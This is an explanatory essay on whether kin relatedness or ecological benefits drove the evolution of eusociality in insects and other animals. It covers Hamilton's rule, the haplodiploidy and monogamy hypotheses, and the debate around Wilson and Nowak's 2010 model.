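# Relatedness versus ecological benefits as drivers of eusociality

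## What eusociality is and what Hamilton's rule says

Eusociality is a form of social life in which some members of a group give up most or all of their own reproduction and raise the offspring of others. Ants and termites are eusocial, as are some bees and wasps and a few other animals, including some aphids, beetles and shrimp and the naked mole rat. Few lineages have evolved eusociality, but those that have are very successful. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, cite a study of one Amazonian site where social insects made up four-fifths of insect biomass.

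Biologists disagree about whether relatedness or ecology is the main driver of eusociality. In nearly every eusocial species, the helpers are close relatives of the young they raise, but the group usually also gains something from staying together, such as a nest worth guarding. The dispute intensified in 2010, when Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued in *The evolution of eusociality* that close relatedness is a consequence of eusociality rather than its cause. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, notes that 137 biologists signed one of the critical replies.

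### Workers and queens

"Eusociality" means true sociality. *Discrete but variable structure of animal societies leads to the false perception of a social continuum* (2016) traces the term to the entomologist Batra, with later extensions by Michener and Wilson. It gives the three usual criteria: adult generations overlap, group members care for the young cooperatively, and reproduction is divided, so that many members are temporarily or permanently sterile.

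In a colony of stingless bees in a hollow tropical tree, for example, the workers raise another female's offspring. Strassmann and Queller describe small female workers building wax cells, fetching food, cleaning and standing guard, while a single queen with a swollen abdomen and worn-out wings walks among them. When she reaches an empty cell, the workers regurgitate food into it one after another until it is full. She lays one egg on top, and the workers fold the wax collar over to seal the cell, where the larva grows to adulthood.

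In facultative eusociality, helpers can still reproduce on their own. Females of *Polistes*, a genus of paper wasps, have the same body form. They often found a nest together and fight for rank, and the losers work. In *Liostenogaster flavolineata*, a Malaysian wasp without distinct castes, females queue for the breeding position in order of arrival, and a female works less hard once she reaches second place. She has a good chance of breeding soon, and foraging is dangerous. Naked mole rats also fit the definition, since workers of both sexes are only facultatively sterile.

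In obligate eusociality, the worker caste is fixed for life and the species cannot return to solitary breeding within a generation. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, describes how queens and workers in these species diverge during development and become adults of different shapes. The workers have normally lost the ability to mate, although in ants, bees and wasps they may still lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. Some writers call only these species eusocial and call the rest cooperative breeders. A worker who can never mate has much less to gain for herself by staying than a helper who may still inherit the nest.

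### Darwin's difficulty

Natural selection works through differences in the number of offspring, so it seems unable to produce workers that have none. Charles Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that sterile insects had at first seemed to him "actually fatal to my whole theory".

Darwin was troubled less by the sterility of worker ants than by how much they differ from both of their parents. He called sterility a "preliminary difficulty" because he saw no very great obstacle to selection producing members that worked and did not breed, if the colony profited from them. But workers also lack wings and sometimes eyes, and they have instincts of their own. A solitary animal acquires such features gradually, because individuals that have them leave more young, whereas a sterile ant has no offspring to inherit its improvements.

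Darwin explained sterile workers in *The Origin of Species* by arguing that selection can act on the family as well as on the individual. He compared this to cattle breeding. A breeder who finds well-marbled meat in a slaughtered animal cannot breed from that animal, but he can breed from its relatives to get more like it. This explanation is correct, but it does not specify how closely related the family must be, or how much good the worker must do, before selection favours her sterility.

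### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton put the argument in quantitative terms, starting from genes. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, explain his idea with a conditional gene, which causes its bearer to give up breeding only in certain circumstances. A queen can carry such a gene without expressing it. If the workers who do express it give enough help to relatives who carry it unexpressed, the gene becomes more common even though the workers die childless. The same reasoning resolves Darwin's greater difficulty, since the queen can pass on genes for a worker's body.

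Hamilton's rule states the condition. Selection favours helping when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them.

Relatedness measures how much more likely a recipient is to carry the actor's genes than a random member of the population is. Nowak and colleagues give the standard expression, *r* = (*Q* − *Q̄*)/(1 − *Q̄*), in which *Q* is the average genetic similarity of individuals who interact and *Q̄* is the average similarity across the whole population. If two random members of a population are alike at 20% of the relevant genes and two siblings are alike at 60%, then *r* between the siblings is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 1/2. Because *Q̄* is subtracted, an animal that helps a random member of the population has *r* = 0 however similar the population is, since such help does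 not make the animal's genes more common relative to alternative versions.

In species where both sexes carry two sets of genes, *r* is 1/2 between full siblings and between parent and child, 1/4 between half siblings and 1/8 between cousins. So a gene for helping a full sibling to breed spreads if the sibling gains more than two offspring for every one the helper loses. A cousin would have to gain more than eight.

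Kin selection and inclusive fitness, two terms used with Hamilton's rule, are easy to confuse. Kin selection is selection on a trait through its effects on relatives that share the genes for it. Inclusive fitness is a way of accounting for that selection by adding up an actor's effects on itself and on others, each weighted by relatedness. Foster (2005) notes that biologists also use "kin selection" as shorthand for the theory, which causes some of the confusion in the debate because a critic of the theory can seem to deny that the process happens.

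Inclusive-fitness accounting must count each offspring only once. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, work through the mistake of double counting. Take a gene that costs its bearer *c* offspring and gives the bearer's full siblings *b* extra offspring in total. The correct inclusive-fitness effect is *b*/2 − *c*. But the bearer's siblings often carry the gene too, so the bearer also receives help, worth *b*/2 on average. If we add that help to the bearer's total, we get *b* − *c*, and the gene appears to spread whenever *b* exceeds *c*. With *b* = 1.5 and *c* = 1, the correct figure is −0.25 and the mistaken one is +0.5. Hamilton therefore told his readers to remove the effects of an individual's social surroundings before adding the individual's effects on its neighbours.

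### Raising siblings or raising offspring

A worker in a typical colony does not help a sister to breed. She helps her mother, and the young she raises are her own brothers and sisters. For this case Bourke writes the rule with two relatednesses:

*r*(siblings) × *b* > *r*(offspring) × *c*

Here *b* is the number of additional siblings that the daughter raises by staying, and *c* is the number of her own offspring that she gives up. Full siblings are related by 1/2 in both this form and the simpler one, but the factor of two disappears because the two forms count different young. A female who helps her sister to breed gets nieces and nephews, which in an ordinary species are related to her by 1/4, half as closely as her own offspring. If she helps her mother instead, she gets siblings, which are related to her by 1/2, as her own offspring are, so she breaks even when *b* equals *c*. If she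 could raise four young alone and can add five siblings at home, selection favours staying.

Relatedness is harder to calculate in ants, bees and wasps (order Hymenoptera) because they determine sex by haplodiploidy, in which fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. A male has only one set of genes, so all his sperm are genetically identical. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they get from their father, which are half of each sister's total, and on average half the genes they get from their mother. Their relatedness is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A male has no father, so a sister shares genes with her brother only through their mother, and her relatedness to him is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the brood contains equal numbers of each sex, her average relatedness to it is (3/4 + 1/4)/2 = 1/2, the same as her relatedness to her own offspring and the same as a termite's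 relatedness to its full siblings.

All of this assumes that the mother mated with one male. Suppose instead that she mated with *k* males who fathered equal shares of her daughters. A worker then shares a father with only one sister in *k*, and the rest are half sisters, related to her by 1/4. Her average relatedness to sisters drops to 1/4 + 1/(2*k*). Brothers stay at 1/4 however many males the queen mates with, since none of those males is their father. With an equal sex ratio the average over the whole brood is

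1/4 + 1/(4*k*)

and the rule becomes *b*/*c* > 2*k*/(*k* + 1). The same formula holds for species with ordinary sex determination.

| Equally successful fathers | Average relatedness to siblings | Siblings that a helper must add for each offspring she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 3/8 | more than 1.33 |
| 3 | 1/3 | more than 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.275 | more than 1.82 |
| Very many | close to 1/4 | close to 2 |

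With two fathers, help must be a third more productive than breeding alone. However many fathers there are, it never needs to be more than twice as productive. Whether early helpers could meet these requirements depends on how productive they were, which cannot be calculated from relatedness. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025) gives one indication, from the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. In its model, eusociality can evolve even when queens mate with two or three males, if colonies grow fast enough. At the growth rate observed in this wasp, it can evolve only when queens mate with one male.

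The break-even result also covers only the choice between staying to help and leaving to breed. Bourke points out that a larva in an established colony faces a different choice, between developing as a worker and developing as a queen. If the colony does best with a certain number of new queens, a larva that becomes a worker lets a sister become a queen in her place. She gives up her own young, to whom she would be related by 1/2, for nieces and nephews, to whom she is related by at most 3/8. So even in a family with one father, a daughter may accept staying at home and still do better by becoming a queen.

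### The rise and fall of the haplodiploidy hypothesis

For about two decades, many biologists thought that a relatedness of 3/4 between full sisters explained eusociality. Hamilton had noticed that a female ant, bee or wasp is more closely related to her full sisters than to her own daughters, so, other things being equal, she passes on more of her genes by raising sisters. This seemed to explain why eusociality had arisen many times in the Hymenoptera and very rarely elsewhere, and why hymenopteran workers are all female, while termite workers are male and female. Nowak and colleagues recall that almost every eusocial group known in the 1960s and 1970s was hymenopteran, and that the hypothesis became standard in textbooks.

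A worker gains from her 3/4 relatedness to her sisters only if she raises more sisters than brothers. When colonies everywhere do that, males become scarce and each male fathers more young. Once females outnumber males by three to one, a brother has three times the reproductive prospects of a sister. This exactly offsets his being a third as closely related to the worker as a sister is, so the advantage disappears. It can persist where some colonies raise mostly females and others mostly males, but that is a much narrower claim than the original.

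The association between haplodiploidy and eusociality across species also weakened. Termites had never fitted it, since both sexes carry two sets of genes. By the 1990s biologists knew of other eusocial animals that are not haplodiploid: a platypodid ambrosia beetle, several separate lines of *Synalpheus* shrimp that live inside sponges, and the mole rats. Nowak and colleagues report that the association was then no longer statistically significant. They add that about 70,000 species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives are haplodiploid, but none is eusocial.

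What remained of the pattern also had a simpler explanation. Female solitary wasps and bees already build nests, catch prey, tend their brood and carry a sting, while the males provide no such care. Strassmann and Queller argue that a lineage with those habits needs to change less before its females look after the young of others.

Most researchers no longer consider the haplodiploidy hypothesis the main explanation, but some think haplodiploidy may still matter. *Extraordinary siblings* (Jones and Barclay, 2025) quotes one review that still regards it as a predisposing factor and another that allows it a possible part but ranks monogamy as more important. The hypothesis's failure doesn't undermine Hamilton's rule, which never required siblings to be worth more than offspring, only that the extra young make up for any shortfall. But kin selection and the haplodiploidy hypothesis had become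 so closely linked that, as Strassmann and Queller observe, doubts about the hypothesis led some biologists to doubt kin selection as well.

### Three questions

Much of the later argument mixes up three questions that can have different answers.

If *r* is zero, no value of *b* satisfies Hamilton's rule, so a helper who truly sacrifices her own reproduction must direct the benefits to relatives. The rule therefore requires some relatedness, but not necessarily high relatedness. Even a colony with very many fathers has an average relatedness near 1/4, well above zero (see the table above).

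Relatedness might be necessary for eusociality everywhere and still not explain why some species became eusocial and others did not. For example, if every mother mates once in a hundred species of wasp, daughters in all of them are related to their siblings by 1/2. If ten of those species become eusocial, the cause must lie in *b* and *c*, which depend largely on ecology. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, call this point "completely obvious from Hamilton's rule" and reject the suggestion that supporters of kin selection had overlooked it.

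Whether inclusive fitness is a sound method depends on mathematics and on what biologists want from a theory. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, consider the method to be of limited value. Wild and West defend it, and blame the latest objections on a misreading of what Hamilton meant by stripping. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, accepts that the criticisms weaken the most general version of Hamilton's rule as a tool for prediction, but thinks the rule is still useful as a framework for organising research. Resolving this dispute would not settle the other two questions. Nowak and colleagues prove that wherever an inclusive-fitness calculation is valid, it gives the same condition as standard natural selection theory, so a biologist could give up the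 method and still find that workers evolve only in families.

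## The case that high relatedness comes first

Biologists who see relatedness as a driver of eusociality make a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim, which follows from Hamilton's rule, is that workers who give up reproduction can evolve only where they help relatives. The strong claim is that fixed worker castes evolved only in families whose mother mated with one male for life, so that every helper raised full siblings. Biologists have tested this historical claim by comparing living species.

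### Why workers need some relatedness

In *Kin selection is the key to altruism*, Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks defended the weak claim against two 2005 articles by Edward O. Wilson, who later co-wrote the 2010 paper. Wilson had argued that competition between colonies, rather than kinship, produces altruistic workers. Foster and colleagues agreed that ecology can matter more than relatedness, but held that *r* must be above zero even when colonies compete.

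Suppose an act costs the helper *c* offspring and gains her group *b* offspring, which the group's *n* members share equally. Selection favours the act when

*b*/*n* + *r* × *b*(*n* − 1)/*n* > *c*

Here *b*/*n* is the helper's own share, and the rest of the left-hand side is everyone else's share weighted by her relatedness to them. If a helper in a group of five gives up 1 unit of fitness to gain the group 3, she gets back only 0.6. The other four members share 2.4, so selection favours the act only if *r* is above 1/6. If the group gained 6 instead, her own share would be 1.2, and selection would favour helping even if the others were unrelated to her. Unrelated ant and wasp queens sometimes start nests together for this reason. A sterile worker gets no share because she has no offspring, so selection can favour her sterility only through relatives.

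Unicolonial ants seem to contradict the view that high relatedness comes first, because their many nests and queens merge into one large society where workers are hardly related to the brood they raise. Foster and colleagues reply that relatedness was above zero when the worker caste first evolved, so these ants inherited the caste from ancestors that lived in families.

Wilson and Bert Hölldobler had also proposed a "eusocial allele", a gene variant whose bearers cooperate whether or not they are family. Foster and colleagues point out that Hamilton had already covered this case, because his *r* measures any genetic correlation between individuals, even without recent common ancestry, though they think family ties are more likely to keep altruism stable. This broad definition of *r* makes the weak claim hard to refute, since almost any gene that directs help to its own bearers counts as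 relatedness. The strong claim is easier to test, because even one worker caste that arose under multiple mating would count against it.

### Why single mating for life matters

Jacobus Boomsma, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, developed the monogamy hypothesis, a strong version of the claim that high relatedness comes first. In *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* (2009), he argues that sterile castes have arisen only where parents who mated for life lived with their offspring.

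The argument starts with a female who mates with only one male in her life. In ants, bees and wasps, she stores his sperm and uses it for the rest of her life. In termites, the king stays with the queen. All her young are therefore full siblings. A daughter is equally related to full siblings and to her own offspring, so Bourke describes her as genetically indifferent between raising siblings and raising offspring. Anything that makes her slightly more productive at home than alone, such as a safer nest, is then enough to favour staying.

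Boomsma adds that this gain can be extremely small, provided that it persists throughout the lives of whole generations of helpers. If the mother changes mates and the second male fathers half of the brood that a daughter will help to raise, the daughter's help must be a third more productive than breeding alone. A helper who can still breed may then leave, but a worker who grew up unable to mate does not have that option, because her body developed before the later brood was fathered. For selection to favour such a commitment, helping must be better than breeding over her whole life, and this condition is easiest to meet when her mother mates with only one male for life.

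Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, says that strict monogamy was only ever conjectured to be necessary for the origin of obligate eusociality, in which castes diverge during development. He distinguishes the conditional altruism of helpers in insect and vertebrate societies, who can still breed, from the unconditional altruism of workers in colonies with fixed castes. In his view, the two evolved independently from solitary or very weakly social ancestors, and there is no evidence that any lineage of ants, bees or wasps moved gradually from one to the other. He has therefore stopped using the word "eusociality", which covers both.

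According to the hypothesis, single mating is necessary but not sufficient for a worker caste to evolve, so ecological differences are still needed to explain why some singly mated species evolved workers and others did not.

Supporters did not always state the claim so narrowly. Boomsma and eight colleagues replied to the 2010 paper with *Only full-sibling families evolved eusociality* (2011), whose title has no such restriction. In *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role* (2019), Nonacs recalls that the reply treated the need to pass through a "monogamy window" as a clear refutation of the 2010 paper. By Nonacs's account, the window applied to helpers who could still breed as well as to sterile castes. Boomsma later took the view that evidence about helpers who can still breed does not count for or against the hypothesis.

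### The comparative study of 2008

The main evidence comes from a study that a team from the universities of Leeds, Sydney and Sussex published in *Science* in May 2008. The team asked whether high relatedness was present when eusociality arose or appeared later. Wilson had suggested that animals first form groups because they survive better together, and that the groups become families only because the young do not move far. If he was right, females in the earliest eusocial species had no particular reason to mate with only one male.

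The team compiled mating data for 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants, recording how many females mated more than once and their effective number of mates, which adjusts for males fathering unequal shares of the brood. If two males father 90% and 10% of a queen's daughters, for example, the effective number is 1/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2, because nearly all the daughters are full sisters. In most of the species, females mated with only one male. About a quarter of the species had an effective number between one and two, and only nine groups of related species had a number above two.

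The team then placed the species on an evolutionary tree and used maximum likelihood to estimate how their ancestors had mated. This method fits a model of how often mating habits change along the branches, then calculates how probable each habit was at an earlier point in the tree. Eusociality arose independently nine times in this order of insects, and the team had data for every eusocial lineage except the allodapine bees. In all eight lineages with data, single mating was the most probable ancestral state.

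| Lineage | Probability that the ancestor was not singly mated | Do any species have workers that cannot mate? |
|---|---|---|
| Sphecid wasps (one eusocial species) | below 0.0001 | No |
| Sweat bees: *Augochlorella* and *Augochlora* | 0.0014 | No |
| Sweat bees: *Halictus* | 0.0014 | No |
| Sweat bees: *Lasioglossum* | 0.003 | No |
| Hover wasps | 0.0026 | No |
| Honeybees, bumblebees and stingless bees | 0.015 | Yes |
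| Paper wasps, hornets and yellowjackets | 0.043 | Yes |
| Ants | 0.034 | Yes |

Boomsma's version of the claim is about fixed castes, which only three of the eight lineages have (last column). The ancestral mating system is also least certain for these three, although the probabilities still strongly favour single mating.

Relatedness also drops when several queens breed in one nest at once, so the team checked for that too. A single breeding queen was the ancestral state in the ants, the hover wasps, and the groups that include paper wasps and honeybees. The result for *Lasioglossum* was uncertain. Outside the ants, bees and wasps, the data were much thinner but mostly fitted the same pattern. Termites and eusocial shrimps generally mate with one partner, and eusocial aphids live in colonies of clones, though female mole rats sometimes mate with more than one male.

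### What the reconstruction can and cannot show

These results make it unlikely that eusociality in insects began in families with many fathers and that relatedness rose later. They provide less evidence about whether single mating helped cause eusociality.

The study covered only eusocial species, so the team acknowledged that it could not tell whether the solitary ancestors were already singly mated or whether single mating and eusociality evolved together. The reconstruction also gives the state of the last common ancestor of the living species in each lineage, and that ancestor may have lived long after eusociality began.

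The missing solitary species matter even more for the question of cause. Wilson said in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* that the study had no data on many lineages that never became eusocial. Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2015) develop this objection in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*. They argue that if most early bees and wasps were singly mated, the ancestors of the eusocial ones would have been too, whether or not single mating helped eusociality evolve. All eight lineages also had haplodiploid ancestors, because every species in the order is haplodiploid, but nobody would take that as evidence that haplodiploidy is the key to eusociality.

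How much this weakens the study depends on how common single mating was. If half of the lineages that could have become eusocial were singly mated, the probability that eight independent origins would all be among them by chance is 1 in 256. If nine-tenths were singly mated, the probability is 43%. In a 2025 letter, Boomsma argues that no study has found multiple mating to be more than a fringe phenomenon in several groups of bees and wasps, including sweat bees and paper wasps, which suggests that the true share was closer to nine-tenths than to half. He uses this to dismiss models of eusociality under multiple mating as unrealistic, but it also supports the objection of Olejarz and colleagues, since it means that workers had few chances to evolve in any other kind of family.

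Birds and mammals offer a better comparison, because many species without helpers are promiscuous. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (Davies and Gardner, 2018) cites studies linking monogamy to helping siblings in both groups. That link makes it harder to attribute the insect pattern entirely to chance. But bird and mammal helpers can usually still breed, so in Boomsma's terms they are evidence about a different kind of altruism.

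### Colonies with many fathers

All honeybee queens mate with many males, as do the queens of some ants, and their colonies seem to benefit from the resulting genetic diversity. Researchers have linked it to steadier nest temperatures in honeybees and to disease resistance in leaf-cutting ants. Nonacs reports simulations in which such benefits easily favour behaviour that lowers relatedness. In these simulations, queens evolve to take more mates, or colonies exchange some of their workers with unrelated colonies. If some of the most elaborate insect societies do better with lower relatedness, it is hard to see why high relatedness should have been essential to them.

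Defenders of the monogamy hypothesis reply that multiple mating came later, after workers had lost the option of breeding alone. A second father makes staying less attractive to a female who can still leave, but a worker who cannot mate or found a nest gives up little reproduction by helping. Her *c* is close to zero, so *rb* can exceed *c* even when *r* is low. She therefore still does best by helping after her average relatedness to the brood has dropped from 1/2 to just over 1/4, and the queen can take more mates without losing her workforce.

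The 2008 team tested this order of events by recording whether workers in each species could still mate and reproduce sexually, then comparing this with the mating data while allowing for shared ancestry. Where explicit information was lacking, the team assumed that workers that differ in form from queens could not mate. Multiple mating was significantly rarer in species whose workers could still mate, and no species with more than two effective mates had such workers. Reconstructing the sequence within lineages gave the same result. In hornets and yellowjackets, for example, workers lost the ability to mate before queens began to mate with many males. In every lineage with fixed castes, workers lost this ability either before multiple mating evolved or at about the same time.

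This is better evidence for the role of relatedness than the finding that all eight ancestors were singly mated. It comes from comparing species that differ in their mating habits, so the prevalence of single mating among early bees and wasps cannot explain it. It also fits a prediction that was not part of Wilson's account.

Nonacs still objects that if high relatedness makes workers give up reproduction, lower relatedness should make them less willing to do so. Lineages whose queens mate with many males should therefore show more conflict. Since sterile workers still have intact genes for reproduction, mutations that restore fertility should also have spread in some of these lineages. But he says nobody has recorded any increase in conflict after the many transitions to multiple mating.

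Multiple mating also gives workers a reason to stop one another from breeding. In ants, bees and wasps, a worker is related by 1/4 to her brothers, by 3/8 to the sons of a full sister and by 1/8 to the sons of a half sister. If the queen has mated with one male, the worker is more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. With more than two equally successful fathers, most of the other workers are half sisters, and the queen's sons are closer kin on average. Workers then gain by destroying each other's eggs, which is called worker policing. Davies and Gardner note that single mating inhibits policing. Hamilton's rule can therefore predict an orderly colony at low relatedness, although the order then comes partly from coercion. Policing explains why workers in such colonies may raise few sons, but it leaves open whether any of these lineages has regained workers that can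 mate.

### When models disagree about single mating

Nonacs reviewed detailed models of whole populations and concluded that single mating can help, hinder or make no difference to the evolution of helpers and sterile workers, often for reasons that have nothing to do with how many males a mother mates with. Hamilton's rule, by contrast, seems to imply that single mating must always make it easier for them to evolve.

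| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| A surviving helper takes over the nest when her mother dies | Helping usually spreads faster under multiple mating |
| The whole group dies with the mother | Helping spreads faster under single mating |
| Workers give up reproduction themselves, or older siblings impose sterility on younger ones, and the queen produces more young | Single mating favours sterility |
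| The mother imposes sterility | The number of mates makes no difference |
| Workers can lay only male eggs, and stopping them gains the queen little or nothing | Multiple mating favours sterility |

The assumptions about a mother's death come from two nearly identical models, one by Nonacs and one by Fromhage and Kokko, that reached almost opposite conclusions. Nonacs reproduced their results by removing nest inheritance from his model, and his own by adding it to theirs. A helper who inherits the nest produces her own offspring, related to her by 1/2 however many times her mother mated, so her relatedness to her siblings is no longer the only thing that matters. This challenges any claim that single mating always favours helping, but not Boomsma's narrower claim, because a worker who cannot mate cannot take over as queen.

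Nonacs also cites field studies of several bee and wasp species in which every daughter can breed. Helpers gained significantly less through their relatives than they could have expected from leaving to breed. This casts doubt on the assumption that helpers stay by choice, and some may stay because their mothers manipulated them.

A separate dispute concerns the last step towards full sterility, in which workers who already cannot mate also stop laying male eggs. Olejarz and colleagues modelled the spread of an allele that has this effect. In the main version of the model the allele is recessive, so a worker is sterile only if she inherits a copy from each parent. Under single mating, the allele can spread when a colony with half its workers sterile, compared with a colony that has none, is more productive by a factor greater than

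(6 + 2*p*)/(5 + 3*p*)

where *p* is the share of males that the queen produces when no workers are sterile. If the queen has mated twice, what matters is the productivity of colonies with a quarter of their workers sterile, and the factor must be greater than

(6 + 3*p*)/(5 + 3*p* + *q*)

where *q* is the queen's share of males in those colonies. If workers initially produce all the males, single mating requires a gain of 20%. This is far from the tiny gain in Boomsma's argument, because the exchange is different. A worker who stops laying gives up sons, related to her by 1/2, for brothers, related to her by 1/4.

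Olejarz and colleagues give an example in which the queen initially produces 80% of the males, and 90% once a quarter of the workers are sterile. For sterility to spread, colony productivity must then rise by 2.7% under single mating but only 1.2% under double mating. Suppose that productivity rises steadily with the share of sterile workers and is 5% higher when all of them are sterile. Under single mating, a colony with half its workers sterile gains 2.5%, which is too little. Under double mating, a colony with a quarter of its workers sterile gains 1.25%, which is just enough. Sterility can therefore spread when queens mate twice but not when they mate once, and Olejarz and colleagues conclude that single mating is not crucial.

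Davies and Gardner traced this result to two features of the model. The allele has an all-or-nothing effect, so when it is rare it makes half of a colony's workers sterile under single mating and a quarter under double mating. Double mating therefore has the advantage whenever a quarter is the better level. Davies and Gardner allowed alleles that make only some of their carriers sterile. Under single mating, a colony can then have any share of sterile workers up to a half, which includes every level possible under double mating. With recessive alleles of this kind, double mating never allows altruistic sterility to spread where single mating does not. Dominant alleles, which act in a single copy, allow some exceptions, but these disappear if both kinds of allele can arise.

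Davies and Gardner's main result covers only altruistic sterility. In the original model, a worker's sterility can also harm other workers, which they call spite and exclude because single mating can inhibit it. The example above appears to be a case of spite. Workers' share of the males drops from 20% to 10% when only a quarter of them stop laying, so each worker that remains fertile has about a third fewer sons. The example shows that sterility can spread more easily under double mating, but it doesn't show this for altruistic sterility.

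Nonacs accepts that Davies and Gardner found no case in which only multiple mating favours sterility, but replies that the number of mates had no apparent effect over an even broader range of conditions in their analysis. He also complains that defenders of inclusive fitness treat inconvenient models as special cases without finding any errors in the models' mathematics. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Davies and Gardner claim that single mating never does worse than multiple mating at allowing altruistic sterility to spread, and that it is sometimes required, which is compatible with the number of mates making no difference much of the time. They also agree with Nonacs that the number of mates should have no effect when the mother controls sterility.

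Both models of male-egg laying start with workers that already cannot mate and show when they will stop producing sons, so neither tests how worker castes began. Boomsma's hypothesis is about how workers lost the ability to mate, and Davies and Gardner therefore call it potentially misleading to set the result of Olejarz and colleagues against it. Complete sterility is also rare, as Olejarz and colleagues point out, and is known to have evolved in only nine of roughly 300 ant genera.

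## The case that ecology comes first: defensible nests and the 2010 model

If most early bees and wasps mated only once, something other than relatedness must explain why only some of their lineages became eusocial. Wilson came to believe that animals become eusocial when they have a nest that takes a lot of work to build, is close to food and is worth defending. In his account, the colony is a family only because its workers are the founder's young.

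### How Wilson changed his mind

In his 1975 book *Sociobiology*, Wilson asked how altruism could evolve by natural selection and wrote, "The answer is kinship." Foster and colleagues quoted this against him three decades later because he had since changed his position. In 2005, he and Hölldobler proposed that competition between colonies is the main force holding them together and competition between individuals is the main force pulling them apart. They thought kin selection was a weak force that could do either. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette (2005) that colonies could even begin with barely related founders.

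His example was a carpenter bee whose females live in pairs, one as queen and the other as worker. Workers usually stay with unrelated queens and leave related ones, so kinship seems to weaken these groups. But a worker who can leave has not given up breeding for good, and she may be staying for her own benefit, like the unrelated queens who start nests together. The bees show that unrelated females can divide work, but not that sterile workers could evolve this way.

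In *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (2007), David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson argued that sociobiology should rest on multilevel selection, in which selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. Edward Wilson applied this to insects in *One Giant Leap* (2008). He accepted that close kinship always accompanies the origin of eusociality, but called it a by-product of the way colonies form. He thought the evidence leaned towards this view but did not prove it. He complained that the terms of kin selection theory were flexible enough to fit almost any result, though he did not call the theory wrong.

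Wilson gave two accounts of how much his view of kin selection had changed. In 2008 he wrote that he had "heavily promoted" the theory in his first books. In an interview with Discover, he doubted that he had changed his mind so much, and described kin selection as a small part of the 1975 book. The first account fits his 1975 remark about kinship better.

### Wilson's evidence against kinship

Wilson reasoned that if kinship held early colonies together, relatedness should stay high after the first generation of workers, but in several wasps with simple societies it drops. He cites an average of 0.21 among unmated females in the hover wasp *Eustenogaster fraterna* and 0.31 among nestmates in another hover wasp, *Parischnogaster mellyi*, compared with 0.75 for full sisters. These figures count against any claim that small colonies need full-sister families to survive. But they are still above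 zero, and hover wasp helpers can mate and breed, so some may stay for a chance to take over the nest.

Wilson also pointed out that most studies have found no sign that social insects recognise degrees of kinship within the colony. Young workers learn the smell of the nest in their first days as adults. In 1903 Adele Fielde put ants of different species together within 12 hours of their emergence, and they lived together more or less peacefully. Wilson took this to suggest that ants are loyal to a nest rather than to kin. However, if the nest contains a family, an ant that helps whoever smells of the nest will nearly always be helping relatives. Nowak and colleagues considered this possibility and thought it more likely that selection had favoured loyalty to the nest and its defence for their own sake. Fielde's experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that ants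 will accept any nestmate they meet early enough.

Nowak and colleagues (2010) also offer ecological reasons for the mating patterns that supporters of the monogamy hypothesis rely on. They suggest that females mate once because long mating trips expose them to predators, and that queens of very large colonies mate many times because they need more sperm. They present these as simpler alternatives but test neither. The need for more sperm could explain why multiple mating evolved late, since very large colonies also evolved late. In *Natural selection drives the evolution of ant life cycles* (2014), Wilson and Nowak no longer treated early monogamy as doubtful and listed its prevalence among the facts that natural selection had to explain.

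### From a solitary nest to a colony

Nowak and colleagues divide the evolution of eusociality into five stages. In the first, animals form groups, for example because nest sites or food are concentrated in a few places, parents and young stay together, or unrelated animals benefit from cooperating. The next stage depends on how cohesive and lasting the group is.

The second stage is the accumulation of pre-adaptations, traits that evolved because they helped solitary animals and that later made colony life easier. The most important is a defensible nest. Another, in wasps and bees, is the way a mother feeds her young. In mass provisioning, she stocks a nest with enough paralysed prey for one larva, lays an egg on it, seals the nest and leaves to build another. In progressive provisioning, she lays an egg and then returns repeatedly to feed the larva, or at least guards it, until it matures.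 If she raises several larvae at once this way, a grown daughter who stays at the nest will find younger siblings that need food.

Progressive provisioning also gives a second female something useful to do. Wilson's example is *Ammophila pubescens*, a solitary wasp that feeds caterpillars to larvae in soil burrows. The mother has to open and close the burrows at feedings, and she loses many eggs to cuckoo flies. Wilson supposed that a guard would considerably reduce these losses, though he had no measurements of guarded nests. Eusocial species don't all need progressive provisioning, since the stingless bees described earlier seal each egg in with all of its food.

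The third stage is a mutation that keeps daughters at the nest. It only has to suppress an existing behaviour, leaving the nest, rather than create a new one. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had identified such a gene, but they give two examples of small genetic changes with large social effects. More than 110 million years ago, ants or their immediate ancestors became able to switch off wing development in some females, which produced wingless workers. In the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, variants of a single gene, *Gp-9*, greatly reduce workers' ability to recognise ants from other colonies and to tell fertile queens apart. Ants with these variants live in dense supercolonies.

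Wilson had also considered a route without a new mutation, in which solitary insects already have the capacity for colony life and a change in the environment makes colony life common. Two species of sweat bee changed in the opposite direction. They switched from gathering the pollen of many plants to gathering that of only a few, which shortened their season. Their generations no longer overlapped, and both species went back to living alone. Wilson inferred that a broader diet could have the opposite effect. The example supports the view that ecology comes first, because he explained the change by the length of the season rather than by relatedness.

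Once daughters stay, selection acts on traits that exist only because group members interact, such as dominance and division of labour. Nowak and colleagues think that defence against predators, parasites and rival colonies was the main pressure at this fourth stage. They add that very few studies have tested this, so their central ecological claim rested mainly on the natural history of living species.

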